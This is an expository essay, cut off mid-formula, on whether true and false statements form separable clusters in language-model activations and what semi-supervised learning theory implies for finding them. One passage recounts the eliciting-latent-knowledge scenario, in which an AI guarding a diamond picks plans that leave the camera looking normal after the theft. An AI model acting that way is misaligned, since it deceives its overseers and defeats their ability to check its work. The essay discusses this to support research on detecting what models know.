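# Do True and False Statements Form Separate Clusters in Language Model Activations?

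## What would it mean for truth to form a cluster?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers at many intermediate stages, and a simple classifier can often tell from those numbers whether the sentence is true or false. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, take this as established and ask how it arises in training. The numbers may also fall into two separate groups, one for true sentences and one for false, with few sentences in between. If they do, a method could in principle find the boundary between true and false by looking for the empty space, without being told beforehand which sentences are true. Such a method relies on the idea that examples in the same cluster mostly share a label. Researchers in semi-supervised learning, which combines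 a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, call this the cluster assumption.

### Activations and the tools for reading them

When a language model reads "The city of Paris is in France." or "The city of Paris is in Japan.", it first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at every token position. The main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. One short sentence therefore yields a few hundred activations, so a researcher has to pick a layer and a position. Each statement in a dataset then becomes a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the dataset becomes a cloud of points.

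The position matters because in models of this kind information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The two example sentences have identical activations at "Paris" because they are the same up to that point. Their activations can differ only from the last word onward, which is why most studies of statements use the final full stop. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which positions affect a model's judgement of a statement. They prompted LLaMA-2-13B to judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true or false, then ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each swap moved the model from answering FALSE towards answering TRUE. Swaps had an effect in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement including its full stop,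 and at the end of the prompt, just before the model answered. The end of the statement seemed to be where the model might represent whether the whole sentence was true, so for this model they studied layer 15 at the full stop.

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier one can train on such points. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a weight and adds up the results. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation μ from the activation h and then compute

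p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where w is the list of weights and σ squeezes any score into the range between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until labelled true statements come out near 1 and labelled false ones near 0. The vector w is then a candidate for a truth direction. The points with a score of exactly zero form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a straight line across a page, and if the probe works, Paris-in-France lies on one side of it and Paris-in-Japan on the other. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers, because a probe takes a reading at one layer and leaves the network as it was.

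A probe's accuracy on its own training statements means little. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 city statements, each with 4,096 coordinates. When there are more coordinates than points, a hyperplane can nearly always fit any labelling, even a random one. The useful measure is held-out accuracy, the share of statements not used in training (478 here) that the probe classifies correctly.

Many studies report AUROC instead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it as the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct item above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two true statements score 2.1 and 0.9 and two false ones score 1.2 and −0.5. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true–false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect whether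 the gap between the true and false scores is wide or tiny.

A probe might succeed on wording alone. Marks and Tegmark built their city statements to guard against this. Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one, and they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so "Japan" at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate whether it is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that classifiers given only the words and short runs of words scored close to chance on most of the truth datasets. In one test, classifiers were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean. The word-only classifier scored 0.49, while the published probes on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models both reached 0.97, so the probes were detecting more than surface form in that test.

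Unlike probes, principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Plots of the first two or three components are a common way to look for clusters by eye in many fields; *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* recommends them for genetic data. But because PCA doesn't take into account which sentences are true, the first component for a few hundred sentences about cities might separate true from false, or sentences about Chinese cities from the rest.

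The other standard method that doesn't need labels is k-means, which sorts points into a number of groups that the researcher chooses in advance. To make two groups, it starts with two provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these last two steps until nothing changes. It will split even a single round blob in half, so getting two groups from k-means is not evidence that the data contained two clusters.

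### Two things that studies call truth

In the Paris example, the label applies to a statement that a person wrote and the model only processed. Marks and Tegmark consider only this sense of truth. They leave out question answering, deceptive expressions of opinion, and compliance with instructions. For example, a model told to answer wrongly may produce "Paris is in Egypt", which is false even though the model followed its instructions. They also use only simple, uncontroversial facts, so, as they acknowledge, their data cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

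A second line of research labels the model's own answers. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?", let it answer at any length, and marked each answer right or wrong against the reference answer, in this case Hartford. Their probes predict that mark. The full stop is no longer the natural place to probe, because the model may keep writing well after it gives the answer. On trivia questions put to Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the tokens of the answer itself.

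Poulis and colleagues call the two senses input-truth and output-truth, and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) likewise distinguishes a direction for correct answers from one for honesty or the truth of statements. A statement about Paris has the same label for every model, but one model answers a question about Connecticut correctly and another gets it wrong. Researchers can also balance a set of statements so that only truth varies with the label, whereas a model makes more of its mistakes on hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* points out that long solutions and low-confidence solutions are wrong more often, and that a probe comparing answers to different questions can succeed by recognising the hard questions. Two clusters of answers might therefore be clusters of easy and hard questions. Findings about statements need a separate test before they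 can be applied to answers, and vice versa.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

A cluster is a dense region of points. The phrase "low-density separation", which is common in this literature, describes the boundary between clusters, not the clusters themselves. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, explain that if clusters are regions of high density, a boundary that keeps them apart will run through a region of low density. If the density of points is pictured as the height of a landscape flooded to some level, the clusters are the islands that remain, and a good boundary runs between them through the water.

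With that in place, "true and false statements separate in the activations" can mean at least four things:

1. A hyperplane divides the true statements from the false ones.
2. Truth accounts for much of the variance in the activations.
3. There is a density valley between the true statements and the false ones.
4. The clusters that an algorithm finds in unlabelled data are the true statements and the false statements.

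High held-out accuracy from a probe supports the claim that a hyperplane separates true statements from false ones, but it does not show that the space around the hyperplane is empty. For example, the median height perfectly separates taller adults from shorter ones, even though more adults are close to the median than to almost any other height.

A feature's prominence is its share of the total variance. For truth, this is the variance of the points along the truth direction divided by their total variance over all 4,096 coordinates. More prominent features appear nearer the top of a PCA, but prominence doesn't determine how the points are distributed along the direction. Points can spread evenly along a line, with large variance and no dip anywhere, while a small feature can have a clean dip in the middle.

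Finding the valley itself requires measuring density, which is nearly hopeless in thousands of dimensions. For flat boundaries, however, *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis, 2015) shows that the density summed over a whole hyperplane can be computed in one dimension, provided the density is estimated by smoothing the sample in the usual way. One projects every point onto the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, draws a smoothed histogram of the results, and takes its height where the hyperplane cuts. A histogram with two humps and a dip between them shows a density valley along that direction. Labels are then needed only to check whether the humps are the true and false statements.

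Researchers do not always specify which of these claims their results support. Poulis and colleagues write that true and false simple factual statements form "clearly separable clusters". Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot in which one axis is the direction of the trained probe, and the plotted plane captures on average about a third of the total variance. Such a plot is good evidence that a flat boundary exists, but it is weaker evidence that anyone would find the same two groups without labels, because the probe's direction was chosen using labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, distinguish more carefully between two findings, that truth often lies along a high-variance direction and that true and false examples are often well clustered. Both findings concern the differences between activations for paired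 texts that are alike except that one is true and the other false, which is an easier setting than a collection of unpaired statements.

The claim about unlabelled clusters matters most to people who want to learn what a model knows when they cannot check the answer. ("Knows" here means that the model's computation carries the information, whether or not its output reflects it.) Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system can choose plans too complicated for people to follow, and some of those plans leave the camera showing a normal picture after the diamond is gone. People can label the easy cases, but they would label the hard ones wrongly because they too can see only the camera's picture. A classifier trained on the easy cases might learn to report what happened to the diamond, or it might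 learn to report what a person watching the video would conclude, and both would give the same answers on every example people can label.

If true and false statements formed two clusters, even in the hard cases, researchers could find the boundary from unlabelled activations and would need only one trusted example to tell which cluster is which. Burns and colleagues suggest that in principle even that example is unnecessary. If two statements fall in different clusters, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The cluster that contains this compound statement is therefore the false one, provided the model handles "and" correctly.

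All of this depends on the clusters tracking truth, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found it easy to produce clusters that track something else. They took prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end. On the original prompts, PCA and k-means sorted the activations of Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, largely by the right answer. On the altered prompts, the same methods sorted them by the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. In a less artificial version, a character named Alice gave her opinion of the review, and the methods recovered that opinion. Farquhar and colleagues could detect the failure because they knew the right answers, which someone asking about the diamond would not.

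## What does the cluster assumption require, and what does it promise?

In a 2000 technical report, Matthias Seeger proposed that two points should have the same label if they are connected by a path that stays in regions where points are relatively dense. In *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, Chapelle and Zien (2005) instead required the boundary between classes to lie where points are sparse. The two versions are nearly equivalent, because a boundary that stays in sparse regions doesn't cross a path that stays in dense ones.

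Neither version implies that every sparse region is a boundary between classes. Statements could form thirty clusters and still satisfy the assumption, as long as each cluster is all true or all false. Someone with a few labels for each cluster could use them to classify the rest, but without labels they would have to guess which sparse regions separate true from false, because the assumption doesn't specify this.

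Mey and Loog place both versions under a broader idea, the smoothness assumption, which holds that points close together probably share a label. This assumption doesn't define "close", but unlabelled data can help to define it. Under the cluster assumption, two points are close when they belong to the same cluster, however far apart they are in a straight line. A related idea, the manifold assumption, has two definitions. Some researchers mean that points near each other along the curved surface on which the data lie tend to share a label, which is almost the same as the cluster assumption. Others mean only that the data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This weaker definition doesn't involve labels, and Mey and Loog report a result by Lafferty and Wasserman that knowing the surface gives no advantage by itself, at least in regression. So finding that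 activations occupy only a few hundred of their 4,096 dimensions would not be evidence that true and false statements form clusters.

### Clusters with a majority label

Seeger's sentence is too loose to prove anything with. It doesn't define "relatively dense", and it doesn't allow for a region where most statements are true but a few are false. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, repaired both faults. Let p(x) be the density of points at position x, and let η(x) be the probability that a point at x has the label "true". Choose a level λ and keep only the positions where the density reaches it:

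Γ(λ) = {x : p(x) ≥ λ}.

The clusters are the connected pieces of this set, with pieces closer together than some chosen distance counted as one. In the picture of a flooded landscape, λ is the water level and the clusters are the islands. The assumption is that η(x) stays on the same side of 1/2 throughout each cluster. A cluster may contain points with the other label, but the majority label must be the same at every position in it.

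Whether the assumption holds can depend on λ. Suppose a dataset mixes statements about cities with statements about Spanish words, and the density of points drops sharply between the topics but less between true and false statements within each topic. When λ is low, there are two clusters, each with half true statements and half false, so the assumption fails. Raising λ splits these into four clusters with one label each, so the assumption holds. But more of the points then lie where the density is below λ and the assumption doesn't apply, and a researcher needs labels for four clusters instead of two. In the preprint of the same paper, Rigollet leaves λ to the user and notes that choosing it from the data would require labels and so weaken the guarantees.

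### Five labels per cluster

Suppose the activations form two clusters of equal size, one 95 per cent true and the other 95 per cent false. A researcher draws five statements at random from a cluster, checks them, and gives the whole cluster the majority label. The vote goes wrong only if at least three of the five are exceptions, which has probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

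or about 0.1 per cent. The expected error over all statements is 5.1 per cent, nearly all of it from the exceptions. With a single label per cluster it would be 9.5 per cent. Labels beyond the fifth can remove only the last 0.1 of a percentage point.

Whether a classifier can get below 5 per cent error depends on where the exceptions lie. If they are scattered at random through the cluster, no classifier that uses only the activations can do better. If they are concentrated in one region, most statements there have the opposite label from the cluster's majority, so Rigollet's assumption strictly fails. A linear probe with enough labels might classify that region correctly, but a method that gives the whole cluster one label cannot.

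Now suppose that the two clusters follow topic, with cities in one and Spanish words in the other, and that half the statements in each are true. Each of the four ways to label the clusters true or false then gets half the statements right, and even a thousand labeled examples would not improve on that. A hyperplane might still separate true from false statements perfectly. In two dimensions, for example, the clusters could sit side by side, with the true statements in the upper half of each and the false ones in the lower half. A horizontal line through both clusters would then separate true from false without error, although the gap between the clusters is vertical.

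### How fast the error falls

Rigollet's theorem generalises the majority vote to any number of clusters. It concerns excess error, the error beyond that of the best possible classifier, which always picks the more probable label at each position. If the clusters are known and n randomly drawn points have labels, the expected excess error on the clusters is at most

2 Σⱼ δⱼ exp(−n δⱼ² / 2), where δⱼ = ∫ |2η(x) − 1| p(x) dx over cluster j.

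The quantity δⱼ combines the size of a cluster with its purity. A cluster that holds half of all points and is 95 per cent pure, with exceptions scattered at random, has δ = 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45. For two such clusters the bound is 1.8 × exp(−0.101n), which is about 1.1 percentage points at 50 labels and less than a hundredth of a point at 100. The bound is loose. At ten labels it allows an excess of 65 points, but the vote with exactly five labels in each cluster has an excess of 0.1 points.

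Under the cluster assumption, the bound on the excess error shrinks exponentially, because each new label multiplies it by a constant factor below one. According to Mey and Loog, the standard rate for supervised learning is a slower 1/√n, so halving the excess error takes four times as many labels. They add that the exponential rate depends on purity. As a cluster approaches an even mixture, δ approaches zero and the guarantee weakens. In a cluster that is 60 per cent pure, a majority vote of five labels is wrong 32 per cent of the time.

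The theorem also covers only points inside the clusters. Rigollet proves that unlabelled data cannot improve the rate of learning outside them, because the cluster assumption doesn't apply there. If a fifth of all statements lie in the sparse region between clusters, that fifth has to be learned from labelled examples alone.

The other difficulty is finding the clusters. When a researcher has to estimate them from m unlabelled points, the preprint's bound gains a term that shrinks only as a power of m, roughly m^(−α). Mey and Loog point out that the number of unlabelled points must therefore grow exponentially with the number of labels to keep the exponential rate. The exponent α depends on the dimension d of the space. For a standard smoothed estimate of the density, Rigollet gives α = γβ/(2β + d), where β measures how smooth the density is and γ how steeply it crosses the level λ. With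 β = 2 and γ = 1, halving the term takes about six times as much data in one dimension and 2^2050 times as much in 4,096 dimensions. Activations may in practice lie near a surface of much lower dimension, which would reduce the data needed, but a theorem about general densities gives no practical assurance in a space of this size.

Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover had already proved an exponential rate in 1995, under a more specific model that Mey and Loog set out. A toss of a biased coin picks the label, "true" with probability π, and the point then comes from a distribution f₁ if the label is "true" and f₀ if it is "false". Castelli and Cover assume unlimited unlabelled data and a mixture that is identifiable, meaning that the unlabelled points alone determine the two distributions and their proportions. Labels then have only one job left, which is to settle which distribution is the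 true one. Each label multiplies the excess error by roughly

ρ = 2 √(π(1 − π)) ∫ √(f₁(x) f₀(x)) dx.

The integral measures overlap. It is 0 if the two distributions share no ground and 1 if they coincide.

This result holds even without a valley between the two classes. Take two equally common normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart. Their sum has a single peak, so by Rigollet's definition there is only one cluster. But ρ is about 0.61, so five labels cut the excess error to about 8 per cent of its starting size. The best possible classifier still errs on 16 per cent of points, because the distributions overlap. Someone who knows that the data come from two normal distributions can use that knowledge, instead of a valley, to work out where each one lies. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the shape that true statements make in a model's activations, so the valley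 matters more for truth.

### How algorithms look for the boundary

Pavlidis and colleagues consider Rigollet's procedure impractical for real problems. Most methods instead push a classifier's boundary away from the unlabelled points, without estimating the clusters.

The transductive support vector machine is the best-known example. An ordinary support vector machine finds the hyperplane with the widest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest labelled point. The transductive version is also trained to keep a wide margin around the unlabelled points. For a labelled point x with label y = +1 or −1, the product y(w · x) is positive when x is on the correct side. An unlabelled point has no y, so the usual substitute is |w · x|, which measures how far the point is from the hyperplane on either side.

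Feofanov, Tiomoko and Virmaux (2023), in *Random Matrix Analysis to Balance between Supervised and Unsupervised Learning*, replace the absolute value with a square so that they can solve the problem exactly. Leaving out constant factors, their method chooses the w that minimises

a Σ (y − w · x)² − b Σ (w · x)² + c ‖w‖²,

where the first sum runs over labelled points and the second over unlabelled ones. The numbers a and b set how much each kind of data counts, and the last term keeps w from growing without limit. The middle term is meant to keep the boundary away from the unlabelled points. On data centred at zero, however, the sum in it is proportional to the variance along w. It therefore rewards any direction along which the points spread widely, whether or not there is a dip in the middle. With a suitable choice of c and only the unlabelled term switched on, Feofanov and colleagues recover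 spectral clustering, which in this linear setting splits the data along the direction of greatest variance. A method can thus go by the name of low-density separation and in fact look for prominence.

Entropy minimisation, which Grandvalet and Bengio proposed in 2004, applies the same idea to classifiers that output probabilities. The entropy of a prediction p,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

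measures its uncertainty. It is 1 bit at p = 0.5, on the boundary, and 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. Training adds the average entropy on unlabelled points to the usual loss on labelled ones, so a boundary that cuts through a crowd of points costs more than one that runs through empty space. There are also uninteresting ways to lower the entropy. Multiplying all of a linear probe's weights by ten makes its predictions more confident without moving the boundary at all, and a boundary far out at the edge of the data makes every prediction confident and identical. Practical versions need some constraint to rule these out.

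The most literal approach is to search for the hyperplane along which the data are sparsest. In *Learning Low-Density Separators*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2008) ask whether an algorithm that sees only a sample can find the hyperplane through the origin over which the integral of p(x) is lowest. Their algorithm counts the sample points in a thin strip around every such hyperplane and picks the hyperplane whose strip contains the fewest. They prove that it converges to the correct hyperplane as the sample grows, provided that the strip narrows, but not too quickly.

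They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee how large a sample will be enough, even on a line. Their argument uses two densities on the interval from 0 to 1. Each is flat except for a very narrow V-shaped notch, at 1/4 in one and at 3/4 in the other. If each notch is a hundred-thousandth of the interval wide, a sample of 1,000 points misses both places about 98 per cent of the time, and then nothing in the sample indicates which density it came from. For any sample size, the notches can be made narrow enough that the sample will probably miss both places.

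In high dimensions, the proof gives no useful guarantee unless the sample is very large. It relies on the share of sample points in every strip being within √((d + ln(1/δ))/m) of its true value, with probability 1 − δ. For the m = 1,594 city statements that Poulis and colleagues used, with d = 4,096 coordinates each, this bound is 1.6 at 95 per cent confidence, which is uninformative because a share can't be wrong by more than 1. Reducing it to one percentage point would take about 41 million statements. Having fewer points than coordinates also causes a problem that doesn't depend on the proof. It lets a hyperplane fit random labels, and for almost any division of the points into two groups, there is a direction along which each group falls on a single value with no points in between. An empty gap in such a sample is therefore little evidence of separate clusters unless it is wide compared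 with the gaps that arbitrary divisions produce, or it persists in new data.

Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that finding the emptiest hyperplane exactly is computationally intractable in high dimensions, and they did not offer a practical algorithm. Pavlidis and colleagues supplied an approximate one. It projects the points onto a direction, smooths their histogram, and adjusts the direction step by step to make the histogram's lowest point as low as possible. The cut must stay within a set number of standard deviations of the mean, because otherwise the lowest density is always in the tail, where the hyperplane cuts off a few outliers or nothing.

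Two of their illustrations show that the result of such a search can depend on the smoothing and the starting point. In one, they drew points from two overlapping normal distributions, then deleted a few to make a narrow artificial gap away from the real valley between the distributions. With heavy smoothing, the algorithm found the valley, but as they reduced the smoothing, the hyperplane moved to the gap. In the other, they ran the algorithm from 100 random starting points on data with fifteen clusters. It settled on three different hyperplanes, none of which cut through a cluster. All three pass through regions where the data are sparse, so if one of them separated true statements from false ones, we could not tell which one from the unlabelled data.

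### When unlabelled data fail to help

Unlabelled data carry information only about p(x), the distribution of the points, so they can improve a classifier only if p(x) is connected with the labels. Mey and Loog describe a model in which one set of parameters governs where the points fall and an independent set governs how labels depend on position. Seeger showed that a researcher who updates beliefs about both sets by Bayes' rule learns nothing about the labels from unlabelled points, however many there are.

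Researchers have also studied how much unlabelled data can help without any assumption. Ben-David, Lu and Pál conjectured that in the worst case unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, which depends on the kind of classifier. Later work confirmed a slightly weaker version for noise-free labels and classifiers of limited flexibility, which include hyperplanes in a fixed number of dimensions. The constant can still be large, as in Mey and Loog's example of two classes that lie on concentric spheres. An algorithm that has found the spheres from unlabelled points needs only one label for each sphere, while an algorithm that uses only labelled points needs more labels as the dimension rises. But this saving depends on each sphere having a single label, which is a form of the cluster assumption.

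Even when the cluster assumption holds, unlabelled data may help little. Singh, Nowak and Zhu found that the benefit depends on the width of the gap between clusters, relative to the amounts of labelled and unlabelled data. Unlabelled points don't reveal a gap that is too narrow, and when the gap is wide, a modest number of labelled points reveals it too, so a supervised classifier does just as well. If true and false statements were very cleanly separated, an ordinary probe trained on labelled statements would therefore have the least need for unlabelled ones.

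When the assumption is false, unlabelled data can make a classifier worse. In the example of the two topics, a probe trained on labels alone could find the line from west to east and make no mistakes. Adding a term that rewards low density, with enough weight, moves the boundary to the sparse region between the topics, where it is right half the time. Feofanov and colleagues note that the weight is hard to choose in practice, because the usual method is to test each candidate on held-out labelled examples, and semi-supervised learning is meant for cases where those are scarce. Krijthe and Loog proved that, for a large family of margin-based methods and under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled points on which the semi-supervised classifier does worse than the supervised one.

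Several researchers have tried to build methods that never perform worse than supervised learning. Li and Zhou's version of the support vector machine collects several wide-margin boundaries and picks the one with the best worst-case performance relative to the supervised classifier. It is never less accurate than that classifier, provided that one of the collected boundaries labels the unlabelled points correctly. This condition is again the low-density separation assumption. Loog's method doesn't need this assumption, but its guarantee applies to the likelihood of the data under a statistical model, so accuracy can still fall.

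Unlabelled data can show that two clusters exist, but not whether the assumption holds. The same points could form one cluster of true statements and one of false statements, or two clusters that each contain an equal mix of true and false statements, because only the labels differ. Mey and Loog conjecture that testing the assumption probably takes as many labels as training a good supervised classifier, in which case testing it first would save no labels.

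That may be right for a general distribution, but two large clusters are easy to test. A researcher can draw 20 statements at random from one cluster and check them. If 95 per cent of the cluster has the same truth value, at least 17 of the 20 will share a truth value 98 per cent of the time. If the cluster is half true and half false, that happens in about one in 400 such samples. The difficulty is that the 20 statements have to be a random sample of the ones the researcher wants to classify, and somebody has to be able to check them. As with the guarded diamond, a cluster that passed the test on easy statements could still mix true and false among the hard ones.

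## Does an accurate linear probe show that there is a gap?

An accurate linear probe does not show that there is a gap, because a boundary can be perfectly accurate even where points are dense, as the median height example showed. A few examples with known distributions show how loosely accuracy, variance and density can be related.

### Why a perfect fit to the training statements means nothing

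Let N be the number of a probe's weights, usually one for each coordinate and one more for a threshold. There are 2^p ways to label p points true or false, and Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, used a counting theorem to find how many of them a hyperplane can fit without error:

C(p, N) = 2 Σ B(p − 1, i), summed from i = 0 to N − 1,

where B(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The points can lie anywhere, as long as there are no coincidences such as three points of a plane on one line.

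The proof, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out clearly, adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first p points that some hyperplane fits. If one of the hyperplanes that fit it also passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so both labels for the new point are possible. Otherwise only one label is. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one weight, so there are C(p, N − 1) labellings that allow both, and

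C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

Repeating this step gives the formula. For the four corners of a square, with two coordinates and a threshold, it gives 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The other two give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

When there are no more points than weights, the sum contains every possible term and C(p, N) equals 2^p, so a hyperplane can fit every labelling. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has 1,500 statements, each joining two claims about cities with "and". Each LLaMA-2-13B activation has 5,120 numbers, so a probe could fit those 1,500 activations perfectly even if the labels were random. With 5,121 weights, a hyperplane can still fit about 99 per cent of all labellings of 10,000 points, but only 0.6 per cent of those of 10,500. This drop occurs around two points per weight, which Cover called the capacity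 of the classifier.

Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if one hyperplane that fits all the training labels puts it on the true side and another puts it on the false side. With 1,500 training statements and 5,121 weights, every new statement is ambiguous. If the labels are random, nearly every new point is ambiguous until the training set reaches the capacity of two points per weight, and about one in nine is still ambiguous at ten points per weight.

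Probes nevertheless do well on new statements. This could be because points of one category bunch together and because training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the categories, neither of which Cover's calculation takes into account. High accuracy on new statements is therefore good evidence that truth is related to position, but it requires only weak bunching, which can occur without a gap.

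### Points spread evenly along a line

Suppose statements are spread evenly from 0 to 1 along the truth direction, and those above 1/2 are true. A probe trained on 1,116 of them will have its boundary between the highest false statement and the lowest true one, and will misclassify about one new statement in 2,200. The AUROC is exactly 1. But the statements are as dense at the boundary as everywhere else, so there is no valley between the true and false ones.

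Language models do compute graded quantities that could behave somewhat like this, such as the probability of a piece of text. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B's log probability for a statement correlates with truth at 0.85 on their city statements. A direction that tracked probability could therefore classify many of those statements correctly even if there were no gap between the true and false ones. For the negated versions ("The city of Paris is not in France"), the correlation is −0.63, so a probe that works on both sets must be using something other than probability.

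A finite sample from an even distribution will still contain gaps. Ben-David and colleagues use a result in their proofs that the widest gap among m random points on a line of length 1 is about ln(m)/m. For 1,500 points this is 0.005, or about seven times the average spacing. An algorithm that cuts at the widest gap would therefore always find somewhere to cut, but the location would be random.

### Two bell curves

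In a more natural model, true and false statements are each normally distributed along the truth direction, with equal numbers of each, different means and the same standard deviation. The model has two groups by construction, but their combined distribution has two peaks only if the means are more than two standard deviations apart. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof of this result and traces it to 1904.

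The proof uses the curvature of the bell curve, which bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation from each. Both curves bend upwards there, so their sum does too, and by symmetry the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. If the means are closer together, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, which is the top of a single hump.

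Schilling and colleagues tested the textbook claim that the combined heights of men and women form two peaks. In survey data on Americans in their twenties, the mean height was 69.3 inches for men and 64.1 for women, with standard deviations of 2.92 and 2.75. Under the normal model, guessing sex from height alone would be right about 82 per cent of the time, but the combined distribution has only one peak.

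When the means are d standard deviations apart, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d/2) and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The density at the boundary follows from the formula for the normal density.

| Distance between means (standard deviations) | Best accuracy | AUROC | Density at the boundary, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
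| 2.00 | 84% | 0.92 | 100% (no dip) |
| 2.56 | 90% | 0.965 | 84% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 0.983 | 64% |
| 3.29 | 95% | 0.990 | 51% |
| 4.00 | 98% | 0.998 | 27% |
| 4.65 | 99% | 0.9995 | 13% |

So a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.92 without any dip in density between the two classes. At 95 per cent accuracy, the density at the boundary is still half that at the peaks, which leaves little empty space for a method that looks for it. AUROC is an especially poor measure of the gap near the top of its range, where a rise of less than 0.01 corresponds to a fall in boundary density from half the peak to 13 per cent of it.

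These figures depend on the proportion of true statements and on the normal model. If 70 per cent of the statements are true, the means have to be 2.72 standard deviations apart before a second peak appears, according to Schilling and colleagues' table. The shape of each group matters even more. The evenly spread line consists of two flat distributions side by side, so a probe can be perfectly accurate even though there is no dip. Two double-exponential distributions, which each have a sharp point in the middle, produce two peaks however close their centres are. At 84 per cent accuracy, where normal curves have no dip, the density between those two peaks falls 42 per cent below them. Working out the depth of a dip from a probe's accuracy therefore requires knowing the shape of the two groups.

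Moving from one direction to the whole activation space doesn't change the threshold for normal distributions. Ray and Lindsay (2005), in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*, proved that two normal distributions with the same spread and orientation can have two peaks, in any number of dimensions, only if

(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₂ − μ₁) > 4,

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means and Σ is the shared covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The left-hand side is the squared distance between the means, in standard deviations, along the direction that best separates the groups. If equal numbers of true and false statements show one peak along that direction, there is no second peak hidden in the other 5,119 dimensions.

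This rule fails when the two groups differ in spread or orientation. Ray and Lindsay constructed two groups whose combined distribution has three peaks in two dimensions, and another two whose combined distribution has four peaks in three dimensions. They also fitted normal distributions to measurements of Egyptian skulls from three periods and found only one peak. The same method gave three peaks for three species of iris. The skulls do come from different periods, but the periods don't form separate clusters in those measurements.

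### When another feature has more variance

Variance-based methods can miss truth even when there is a clear valley between true and false statements. The example is again an even mix of statements about cities and Spanish words, with half of each true. Within each of the four groups, activations have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The true and false means are 4 apart in one direction, and the topic means are 8 apart in a perpendicular direction.

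The variance along a direction is the variance within groups plus the square of half the distance between the group means. This is 1 + 2² = 5 for truth and 1 + 4² = 17 for topic, so the first principal component follows topic. K-means with two clusters also splits the statements by topic, because it minimizes the variance within clusters, and splitting by topic removes about 16 units of variance, compared with about 4 for truth. The resulting clusters therefore classify statements as true or false no better than guessing.

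A probe trained on labels would classify 98 per cent of the same statements correctly. The density at its boundary is only 27 per cent of the peak, so there is a valley there, but the most prominent valley lies elsewhere. A single broad hump with a standard deviation of 4.1 (a variance of about 17) would determine the first principal component just as well.

With only the city statements, the competing direction disappears, and both PCA and k-means would separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark built each of their main datasets around one topic and one sentence pattern for reasons like this. Statements could still group mainly by wording. When they took activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the top principal components sometimes grouped together statements ending in "China", whether true or false. In LLaMA-2-7B, comparisons of numbers grouped by features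 such as whether the token "eighty" was present. Taking the difference between the activations for two contrasting texts reduces the problem because subtraction cancels much of what the texts have in common.

### Why searching for two peaks can mislead

We can instead ignore variance and search for a direction along which the statements form two humps. This is an example of projection pursuit, the search for projections with interesting shapes. A common measure of shape is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and reaches its minimum of −2 only when half the points sit at one value and half at another.

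For two equal normal groups d standard deviations apart, the excess kurtosis is

−(d⁴/8) / (1 + d²/4)².

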